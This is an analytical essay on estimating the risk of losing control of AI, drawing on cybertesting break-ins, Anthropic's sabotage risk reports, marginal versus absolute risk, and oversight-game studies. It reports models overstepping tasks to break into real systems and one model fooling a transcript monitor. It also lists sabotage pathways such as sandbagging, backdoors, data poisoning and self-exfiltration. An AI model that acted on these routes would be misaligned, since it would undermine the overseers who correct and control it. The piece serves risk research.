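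The four developers clearly shared a supplier. Constantin (2026), *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches they disclosed were all part of the same issue. The developers also shared at least some of the test design. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario in which a fictional company was accidentally given the same name as a real domain. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the same kind of coincidence. But a single scenario can't explain every incident, because Anthropic's came from several.

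Irregular concludes that the disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make them a single incident. The right count depends on its purpose. A measure of harm should include every break-in, because each affected a real organisation, but an estimate of how often such faults arise should count the shared fault only once. Otherwise, four press statements would be mistaken for four independent pieces of evidence.

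Irregular puts the frequency of incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it doesn't give the total number of incidents. This rate can't serve as a failure rate for Meta's or Google's models, because it doesn't separate one developer's runs from another's.

The models' behaviour may also link the incidents, but this is less certain. Irregular thinks the incidents show nothing notable about any specific model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could exploit it. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as intended). It changed its view in September, after finding that its models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and took harmful actions to finish the task.

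The UK institute's results support the later view. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The institute had allowed internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection like Irregular's can't explain those runs. Models from at least two developers will sometimes go beyond the task when they have the opportunity, but there is too little public evidence to say the same of Meta's and Google's models.

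### From test runs to the world

Suppose people around the world start 10 million sessions with AI agents every day, an invented number. If the rate of one incident per 47,002 sessions applied to them, there would be about 213 break-ins a day, or 78,000 a year. The Poisson interval for the daily figure would run from about 44 to 620.

The calculation fails even inside Anthropic. If the rate applied to all 481 million transcripts in the wider search, the company should have found about 10,000 incidents, including about 200 if it applied only to the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, but it found four. The search may have missed some, but it would have to have missed nearly all of them for the rate to hold.

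The most obvious difference between the tests and ordinary use is the tasks. In the tests, people had instructed the models to attack something, and Anthropic says cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce the behaviour seen in the incidents because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Some of the exercises had also become impossible to solve as intended. Most ordinary sessions involve no attack. They also last much less than 10 hours, so a run and a session are different amounts of exposure.

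Safeguards differ as well. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents and found that the cyberattack filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. A separate filter in its coding product would have stopped two. However, a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and this reasoning misled the monitor too.

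Permissions, however, may expose a larger share of sessions in real use, because an open internet connection was an accident in Anthropic's tests but is normal for many deployed agents. The choice of test affects the estimate even more. At Mythos 5's rate in the UK tests, nine runs in 43, 10 million daily sessions would produce about two million incidents instead of 213. The UK institute included failed attempts, while Anthropic's July count covered only successful break-ins. Neither rate is a fixed property of the model that can be applied to other settings.

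Even a correct forecast of break-ins would not give a probability of losing control of AI. Anthropic found that its models kept to the exercises they had been given and did not try to conceal what they did. Based on the damage reported, all four incidents would be Deviations, the lowest of Stix and colleagues' grades. Estimating the probability of a permanent loss of control would also require the chance that such an incident escalates beyond recovery. None of the four did, but four is a very small sample. The exact version of the 3/*n* rule, which is needed for samples this small, gives an upper bound of about 53% on the chance of escalation per incident.

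## What does a safety case for one model cover, and what does it leave out?

Counting incidents can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely, so a developer has to argue from what it knows about its model and safeguards. Anthropic has published such arguments for single models, starting with a pilot for Claude Opus 4 in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the first two.

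### Three verdicts and no probability

All three reports concern the chance that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later disaster. In the first two, Anthropic calls this sabotage risk, which excludes disasters that people deliberately cause. Anthropic expects any loss of control to come about through sabotage, though sabotage could also lead to other catastrophes.

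| Model | Event assessed | Verdict | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe | Very low, but not completely negligible | None |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | Very low but not negligible | None |
| Mythos Preview | Misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later "significantly harmful" outcome | Very low, but higher than for previous models | None |

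In the pilot, Anthropic says it did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a probability. The reports do contain many narrower measurements. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitor model noticing. Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time when its reasoning was hidden from the monitor, and never when it reasoned at length in the monitor's view. But the testers had told it to attempt the harmful task, so the 26% does not measure how often it would try without being told to.

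For Mythos Preview, Anthropic splits the risk much as Clymer and colleagues do, into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Anthropic has "moderate confidence" that Mythos would not attempt any of the harms the company considered. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. The overall risk is then 0.05% if moderate confidence means 95%, and 0.2% if it means 80%. Only the 0.05% risk is below Clymer and colleagues' example threshold of 0.1%.

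Anthropic does not claim to have met any such threshold. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they chose the name "risk report" over "safety case" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it was below a level set in advance.

The verdicts are also hard to compare with each other. The last one rates Mythos Preview as riskier than its predecessors but doesn't indicate by how much. It also concerns a "significantly harmful" outcome instead of a catastrophic one, and that seems to be a broader category. Anthropic considered Mythos its best-aligned release to date, but attributes the higher risk to Mythos being much more capable than earlier models and to its staff letting Mythos work more autonomously.

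None of the verdicts specifies a time period either, though the risk can outlast the deployment. If Opus 4 had hidden a weakness in Anthropic's software, the weakness could cause harm years after the company retired the model.

### What counts as one model

A verdict on one model covers all its copies. The copies share whatever goals training gave them, but Anthropic relies on their having no shared memory. If one copy came across a text that turned it against its users, it could only spread the text through code, internal messages or other channels that staff and automatic monitors can read. Anthropic thinks somebody would probably notice if such a text reached hundreds of copies within a few days. Monitoring would help less if training had given every copy the same dangerous goal, because they would have less need to communicate.

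Versions are harder to define. Early snapshots of Opus 4 were often incoherent. Some took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because their training data included published transcripts from Anthropic's research on deception. The finished model was much more stable. Anthropic treats nearly any further fine-tuning (extra training of an existing model) as producing a new model. The exception is a patch that uses less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic doesn't expect to change the model's behaviour.

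Most of the analysis concerns use inside Anthropic, where models tend to get the most powerful permissions first. Internal use also has different safeguards. For Opus 4.6, an automatic monitor checked at least 10% of most employees' prompts in the company's coding tool, while outside use had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond the ordinary ways of reporting odd behaviour. The Mythos Preview update leaves out harm through external use because only a small group of customers had access, so its verdict would not extend to a general release of the same weights.

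### When an old report covers a new model

In the pilot, Anthropic lists 13 claims that its conclusion depends on, with examples of what would put each in doubt. The report covers a later model if none of the claims has come into doubt.

Some claims concern the model. For instance, it must not reason much better than Opus 4, and Anthropic defines "much better" as at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. It must also have gone through at least a shortened alignment audit, a set of tests for dangerous goals and behaviour. Other claims concern the model's surroundings. The conclusion is in doubt if a major government starts to rely heavily on AI for important decisions, or if fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing somewhere it could cause harm.

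Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 a shortened audit, found no more cause for concern than with Opus 4, and counted it as covered by the Opus 4 safety case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorses that decision, based partly on unpublished details about how the two models differ.

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 fell outside the rule. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were better at recognising tests, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence. The old evidence no longer applied to them, though they weren't necessarily more dangerous, and Anthropic says they represented progress in alignment training. Both were already in use when the pilot came out, so even then it did not cover the newest models.

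Under one of the limits, a new model must have less than five times as much reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the previous covered model, which need not be Opus 4. If three successive models after Opus 4 each had four times as much as the one before, each would stay within this limit, but the last would have 64 times as much as Opus 4. The limit on reasoning ability would probably keep the safety case from covering all three, because Anthropic measures that limit from Opus 4 itself.

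Anthropic used a similar list of conditions for Opus 4.6 but dropped the one that no other major developer uses Claude at scale. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR only "mostly" agrees that the risk from later models that meet the conditions would be low. METR wanted the dropped condition restored because a developer with weaker safeguards might give the model better opportunities for sabotage. In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic gives no list and says only that it is likely to repeat the analysis for any training run that could plausibly change the result.

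### The argument from earlier models

A new model has no record of its own, so Anthropic relies partly on the records of its predecessors. For Opus 4.6 the argument goes as follows:

1. Many people have used earlier models such as Opus 4.5, sometimes for high-stakes work, and researchers have searched them for dangerous goals.
2. If one of those models had consistently pursued such goals, somebody would probably have seen warning signs.
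3. Nobody did, so the earlier models probably lacked such goals, and Anthropic's training tends not to produce them.
4. Opus 4.6 came from similar training and is not dramatically more capable.
5. It is therefore very unlikely to have such goals either, and testing would probably have caught a slight change for the worse.

Anthropic warns that this argument cannot clear all future models in advance, because it requires a close, well-observed predecessor. Someone could also corrupt the training data between two otherwise similar models. And a model with dangerous goals might avoid acting on them for months to escape detection. Anthropic thinks this last case is very unlikely without some intermediate failure that would have given a warning.

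The quiet model matters most, because step 2 fails for it however many predecessors have clean records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that Anthropic's training gives every model in the line the same dangerous goal, and that a model with the goal has a 90% chance of showing it. One clean record reduces the 5% to about 0.5%. If each model independently has a 90% chance of showing the goal, five clean records reduce it to about one in 1.9 million. But the other 10% might be the chance that no model shows the goal until it is powerful enough to succeed. In that case, the models share the hidden flaw as well as the clean record, so five clean records are no more evidence than one and the probability stays at about 0.5%.

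Anthropic's pilot contains a real example of a shared flaw. Anthropic relied partly on its models' written reasoning to detect bad intentions. It first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on that reasoning, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. According to the final version, training probably discouraged both Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic was using Sonnet 3.7's good record as evidence about Opus 4, and that record had not revealed the problem. This doesn't mean that either model had dangerous goals.

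Earlier models also help to examine later ones. Opus 4.5 scored some of the tests of Opus 4.6 and monitored its use inside the company, so a flaw shared by both models could affect the scoring and monitoring. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the scoring. They also tested whether a model would overlook misbehaviour by another copy of itself and saw nothing concerning, although Opus 4.5 did much of the grading in that test too.

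A clean record also depends on how hard people look for incidents. An early version of Opus 4.6 carried out a break-in before Anthropic published its safety case for the model, but the company discovered it only months afterwards. The incident doesn't refute the case's conclusion, because it showed recklessness but no hidden goal. But the later break-ins by Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were similar, as one would expect if the models shared a fault.

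METR doubted step 4. Based on private information from Anthropic and its own measurements, it thought Opus 4.6 might differ too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance. Anthropic also gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. The argument is therefore weakest when a model is far more capable than its predecessors, which is also when a safety argument is most needed.

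### Eight pathways, and who completes the harm

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes eight pathways to catastrophe, which it considers representative but not exhaustive. The pilot had a ninth, in which the model leaks the company's secrets. Anthropic judged this pathway the least well defended against, but also the furthest from catastrophic harm. The Mythos Preview update keeps only the first six pathways in the table.

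Each pathway only creates the conditions for a catastrophe. The last column shows who would complete the harm. Anthropic doesn't sort the pathways this way, but its descriptions suggest these answers.

| Pathway | What the model would do | Does another AI system complete the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging | Often do worse safety research than it could | Usually, a later model that the research failed to make safe |
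| 2. Targeted sabotage of safety research | Corrupt a few important experiments or systems | Usually, a later model that the research failed to make safe |
| 3. Code backdoors | Hide weaknesses in Anthropic's software | Yes, a later model that exploits them |
| 4. Poisoned training data | Plant data that gives a successor bad goals | Yes, the successor |
| 5. Self-exfiltration | Copy its weights to an outside server and operate from there | Not necessarily |
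| 6. Rogue internal deployment | Run unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers | Not necessarily |
| 7. Sabotage at other AI developers | Undermine research at another company | Usually, the other company's models |
| 8. Decision sabotage in governments | Skew the information that reaches officials | No, officials act on it |

Suppose Opus 4.6 poisoned a successor's training data and the successor then caused a catastrophe. Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 covers outcomes that the model's misaligned actions "substantially enabled", so the catastrophe would count toward the risk from Opus 4.6. It seems it would also count toward the risk from the successor, whose own misaligned actions caused it.

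Counting the harm twice makes sense when deciding whether to release a model, since withholding either model would have prevented it. But adding the accounts together then overstates the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two models has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe without the other, and that there is a further 0.1% chance that the first poisons the second and the second then causes one. Each model's account shows 0.3%, so the two add up to 0.6%, but the total risk is at most 0.5%.

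Developers may train a new model on an older one's outputs, which often passes on the older model's tendencies. In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic does not count this as part of the poisoning pathway, because Mythos would have taken no misaligned action. The successor would be misaligned for the same reason as Mythos, so the fault belongs in the successor's risk assessment. That seems fair as long as every successor gets its own assessment. If a developer instead extended an old report to the successor after a shortened audit, both the report and the audit might miss the inherited fault.

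Including harm by later systems also requires an estimate of how dangerous those systems will be. Anthropic gives priority to cases in which Mythos Preview could greatly increase the likelihood of major harm by future AI, for example by raising the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance (again an invented number) that Mythos raises the chance of a global catastrophe by half. If that chance was already 2%, Mythos would add one percentage point, and its expected contribution is 1 in 100,000. If the starting chance was 20%, the expected contribution is ten times as large. Calculating it therefore requires an estimate for civilization as a whole, as well as information about the model.

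### Why assess one model at a time?

A model's weights are fixed once training ends, so different testers can examine the same object, and the developer has to decide whether to release it. Small changes in fine-tuning can alter a model's alignment, which is a reason not to assume that one model's results apply to the next. Before it launched Opus 4.6, Anthropic had committed to writing a sabotage report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and it wrote the Opus 4.6 report to meet that commitment.

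But evidence may arrive too late for the release decision. The report on Opus 4.6 came out after the launch, and METR (2026) would have been less confident in the verdict if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This dependence on evidence from public use is more serious because METR was also uncertain whether Anthropic's tests would expose a model that was hiding its goals, and thought that a survey of 16 employees was not a reliable way to catch dangerous new abilities.

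Safety engineers have a more basic objection to judging a component by itself. Those who follow Nancy Leveson treat safety as a property of a whole system in its setting, so a part that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another. Anthropic largely accepts this in its reports. The verdict on Opus 4.6 rests partly on code review, limits on network traffic and people who check the research. None of these is part of the model, so the verdict applies to Opus 4.6 as Anthropic and its customers were using it in early 2026.

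Some faults also lie in a company's processes rather than in any one model. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought that these posed no significant safety risk at Mythos's level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. If each report describes only how such errors affect one model, readers could easily miss that they affect several.

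Developers can also assess the whole company, as Anthropic does in its company-wide reports of February and August 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when companies release models. Repeated assessments can detect changes in how a company uses its models, which a report written at launch would miss. But a company could start using a dangerous new model the day after an assessment ended, so it would still need some safety case for that model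 before deploying it.

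## How does one developer's risk relate to the risk from the whole industry?

In February 2026 Anthropic began assessing the risk from the whole company as well as from single models. The new third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, the February *Risk Report* (2026), "is not scoped to a single AI model" and covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use.

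### From one model to one company

Separate reports on two Claude models can both include the same catastrophe, and a company-wide report can avoid this double counting. Reports from different companies can still count the same catastrophe twice, because a Claude model could sabotage a rival's research and the rival's model might then do the harm.

A company-wide assessment can also cover risks that come from how the company works, but only if the assessors know about them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such risk. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months, until April 2026, they did not run on its contractors' chats. The February report missed this, and Anthropic has since changed its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very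 low" to "low".

Two of the four risks in the February report bear on loss of control. Anthropic rated sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" and automated research, in which AI speeds up technical progress dangerously, "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support the rating for automated research. METR had also seen five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Neither rating is a number, although Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". As thezvi points out, nothing strictly defines "very low", "low" or "medium".

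"The company as a whole" also has limits. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a report must cover every public model, but it must cover an internal model only if the model's risks significantly exceed those already reported or it does large-scale research on its own. If ten internal models each posed the same risk as one in an earlier report, the company could leave out all ten, though together they might pose up to ten times the risk. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

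### What the August report adds up

The second report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), defines its misalignment risk more precisely, as the expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from misaligned computations by the models it covers. It mainly covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which is slightly more capable. A computation counts as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's rules for the model.

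Expected harm is the average of the possible amounts of harm, weighted by their probabilities, so it differs from the probability of losing control. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a certainty of 10,000 deaths have the same expected harm.

Anthropic first sets aside misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, and harm that comes about through anything other than the eight pathways, judging both risks to be low. It divides the rest into three kinds of misalignment. Some is already known. Some may be unknown and pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs. Some may be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

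risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The table gives Anthropic's ratings, with an invented example in which the worst catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm.

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low | 100% × 0.5 × 10% = 0.05 |
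| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low | 1% × 100 × 40% = 0.4 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low | 5% × 20 × 10% = 0.1 |

The example totals 0.55 units. Almost three quarters of that comes from pervasive misalignment, although it is the least likely kind, and its estimate is also the hardest to defend. Thezvi objects that pervasive misalignment could only be present if Anthropic had failed to detect it, and that the company would then probably have failed to prevent the harm too. If safeguards let through 90% of the harm from pervasive misalignment instead of 40%, the total would nearly double, to 1.05.

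The factors can also be wrong together. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. The company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. A model with that ability could hide its misalignment from tests and get past the safeguards. If this doubled both the probability and the unprevented share for the two unknown kinds, the total would nearly quadruple, from 0.55 to 2.05.

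The August report raises the overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cites recent cybersecurity incidents and its greater uncertainty, but thinks its arguments would probably still support "very low". Thezvi disagrees and leans towards "medium". Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", so Thezvi objects that a total that includes it can't be "very low". Thezvi also doubts Anthropic's argument that it would probably have noticed serious misbehaviour, because it found the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests only when it went back through old records. Finally, Thezvi thinks that having an answer to eight anticipated dangers is little evidence of how a company would cope with one it had not anticipated. This seems right, since Anthropic chose the dangers and the defences together.

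The definition of the event being rated changed between February and August, so the change in rating does not measure how much the risk grew. In February Anthropic included "innocent mistakes" that a model makes when the stakes are high, but the August definition leaves out honest mistakes. thezvi considers this a serious omission, because much of the damage in OpenAI's recent incidents was a side effect of what its models were trying to do.

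Outside scrutiny of the new rating has been limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing from the review and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

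### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic's systems are only part of the danger from AI, so its Risk Reports describe two levels of risk. Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk its systems impose "over and above the risks posed by other AI developers' systems". Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours".

Absolute risk is therefore the risk in a hypothetical industry made up of companies like Anthropic. It does not estimate the world's actual risk, which depends on what the other companies are like.

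As an invented example, suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of causing the same catastrophe, which can happen only once. If their chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41.0%. With only four developers, the total would be 34.4%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 6.6 percentage points.

In this example, the absolute risk equals the actual total only because the five developers are alike. In the next table, one developer's own risk stays at 10% while the risk from each of its four rivals changes.

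| Risk from each rival | Developer's marginal risk | Developer's absolute risk | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 points | 41% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 6.6 points | 41% | 41% |
| 20% | 4.1 points | 41% | 63% |

The developer's marginal risk falls by more than half as its rivals become more dangerous, although it has done nothing to improve its own systems. Its absolute risk stays the same, so it is the better measure of the developer's own conduct. But 41% is about three times the actual total in the first row and only two thirds of the actual total in the last row.

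Anthropic's policy uses "absolute risk" in a second way. Version 3.4 requires each Risk Report to analyse "remaining absolute risk", which it describes as the risk left after Anthropic's own safeguards. If this covers only the risk from Anthropic's systems, the developer in the example would report 10%, whereas under the February report's definition it would report 41%. A reader who saw only "absolute risk" could not tell which figure was meant.

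### When every developer adds nothing

The 41% figure is based on the assumption that the developers' chances of causing the catastrophe are independent. Suppose instead that all five use the same training method, which has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would lead every one of them to cause the catastrophe, and that nothing else could cause it. Each developer still has a 10% risk, but either all five fail or none does, so the total risk is also 10%. Removing any one developer would leave the total at 10%, so each developer's marginal risk is zero.

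| How the five risks are related | Total risk | Each developer's marginal risk | Sum of the five marginal risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 6.6 points | 32.8 points |
| Half from a shared flaw, half independent | 27.5% | 4.0 points | 20.1 points |
| All from a shared flaw | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, each of the five companies could truthfully say it adds nothing to the danger, even though the world faces a 10% risk of catastrophe. If all five stopped using the method, the risk would disappear. Small marginal risks therefore do not show that the total risk is small, because they can also occur when the catastrophe would happen whether or not any one company took part.

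The developers' marginal risks add up to less than the total risk, even when the developers are independent. A developer's marginal risk includes only the cases in which it alone would cause the catastrophe. There is an 8.1% chance that at least two of the five would cause it, and no developer's marginal risk includes these cases, so the marginal risks sum to 32.8% while the total risk is 41%.

Shared flaws make absolute risk harder to estimate as well. If every company had similar models and practices, they would probably share more flaws than real companies do. For the developer in the example, the estimate could be anywhere from 10% to 41%, depending on how much of the risk is shared, which Anthropic's definition doesn't specify.

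The examples so far have treated the rivals' risk as fixed, and the policy seems to do the same. In it, Anthropic describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But a developer can change its rivals' risk. Suppose the fifth developer's safety research reduces each rival's risk from 10% to 7%. The total risk from five independent developers is then 32.7%, slightly less than the 34.4% without the fifth. If competition from the fifth developer instead makes its rivals hurry, raising their risk to 12% each, the total becomes 46%. The fifth developer has then added 11.6 points, more than its own 10%.

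In the February report, Anthropic argues that being a leading AI company lets it make safer practices practical for others and inform the public, and that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test". The argument could be correct, but to judge it, a reader has to consider Anthropic's effect on rivals as well as the safety of Claude.

### What a company promises when its rivals are careless

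The difference between marginal and absolute risk affects what Anthropic is willing to promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In the third version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

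Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused to improve its safety measures while the others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

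One objection is that a developer's promise to keep its own risk acceptable now depends on other developers. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the new policy contains no hard commitments, only soft ones and aspirations. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

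The policy does contain some conditional commitments, which apply to models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
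- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. That situation has the highest total risk in the earlier table, and it is also where a company can most easily argue that it adds little risk. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

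The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to rely on marginal risk without saying so. If it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high, and goes ahead partly because its rivals would pose the risk anyway, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

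Other leading developers had already made some allowance for rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and makes the company's own adoption of them partly dependent on what others do. Meta's framework from the same month bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model could stay below them because other tools already made the same outcome possible.

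OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn, since only the safer one may relax. The condition is less useful when a third company has hardly any safeguards, because every other developer could then relax to just above that level. The test of overall risk might not stop them either. In the shared-flaw example, the five developers could drop their protection against the flaw one after another, and once the first had done so, the others would not increase the total risk.

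## Where do civilization-wide probabilities come from?

Comparing one developer's risk with everyone's requires an estimate of the total. A civilization-wide probability is the chance that humanity loses control of AI through any system, usually within a stated period. Published estimates of this or similar probabilities range from well below 1% to more than 99%. Researchers have produced them in four main ways, and the table gives one example of each.

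| Method | Event | Period | Conditions | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of AI oversight | Highly advanced AI poses an existential threat | None stated | Such an AI exists | 90% |
| Fault tree | Humans lose control of advanced AI that can act strategically on its own | Until 2070 | Safeguards fail independently | 12.8% |
| Chain of conditional probabilities | AI that seeks power causes an existential catastrophe | Until 2070 | None, because the chain includes them | About 5%, later over 10% |
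| Expert survey | AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | None stated | None stated | 5% (median) |

No two rows describe the same event, and only two have a deadline.

### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) define the Compton constant as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They named it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly approved the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945 after hearing that it was very unlikely to set the atmosphere on fire.

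Their estimate concerns a plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people. A weaker, trusted AI system checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of an even stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues studied single steps of this chain as games between a Guard and a "Houdini", a model they told to evade the Guard. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a flaw that Houdini has hidden in a program. In Wargames, Houdini tries to escape from a fictional AI company over five simulated months, and a third model decides what happens.

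The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the scale chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines showing how each side's rating in a game changes with its general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped Houdini more than the Guard, while in Debate it helped only the Guard.

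Every step of the chain has to succeed, so the success rates multiply. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but also adds another chance to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Guard leads by 400 points in a game when both sides have equal general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. Oversight of a system 400 points more capable then succeeds 50% of the time in a single step. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, the overall success rate falls to 56%.

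For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success is 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from the fitted lines because they had run only single steps. The Debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

### From four games to 90%

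In May 2025 The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, one of the four researchers, had calculated the existential danger from a highly advanced AI and put its probability at 90%. The article gives no derivation, and the figure isn't in the paper. It may come from Backdoor Code and Wargames, where the chances of failure are 90.0% and 90.6%. Getting from those games to a 90% risk for the world takes several assumptions:

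- The first superintelligent system is about 400 points more capable than the best trusted overseer. A smaller gap would generally lower the risk.
- Real oversight resembles Backdoor Code or Wargames. If it resembled Debate, the same calculation would give 48%.
- The system tries to escape. The Houdinis tried because the researchers told them to.
- A failure of oversight leads to a permanent loss of control, with no other safeguard to stop it.

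Engels and colleagues don't make these assumptions. They describe the games as simple and say the method would estimate the Compton constant once someone applied it to more realistic settings.

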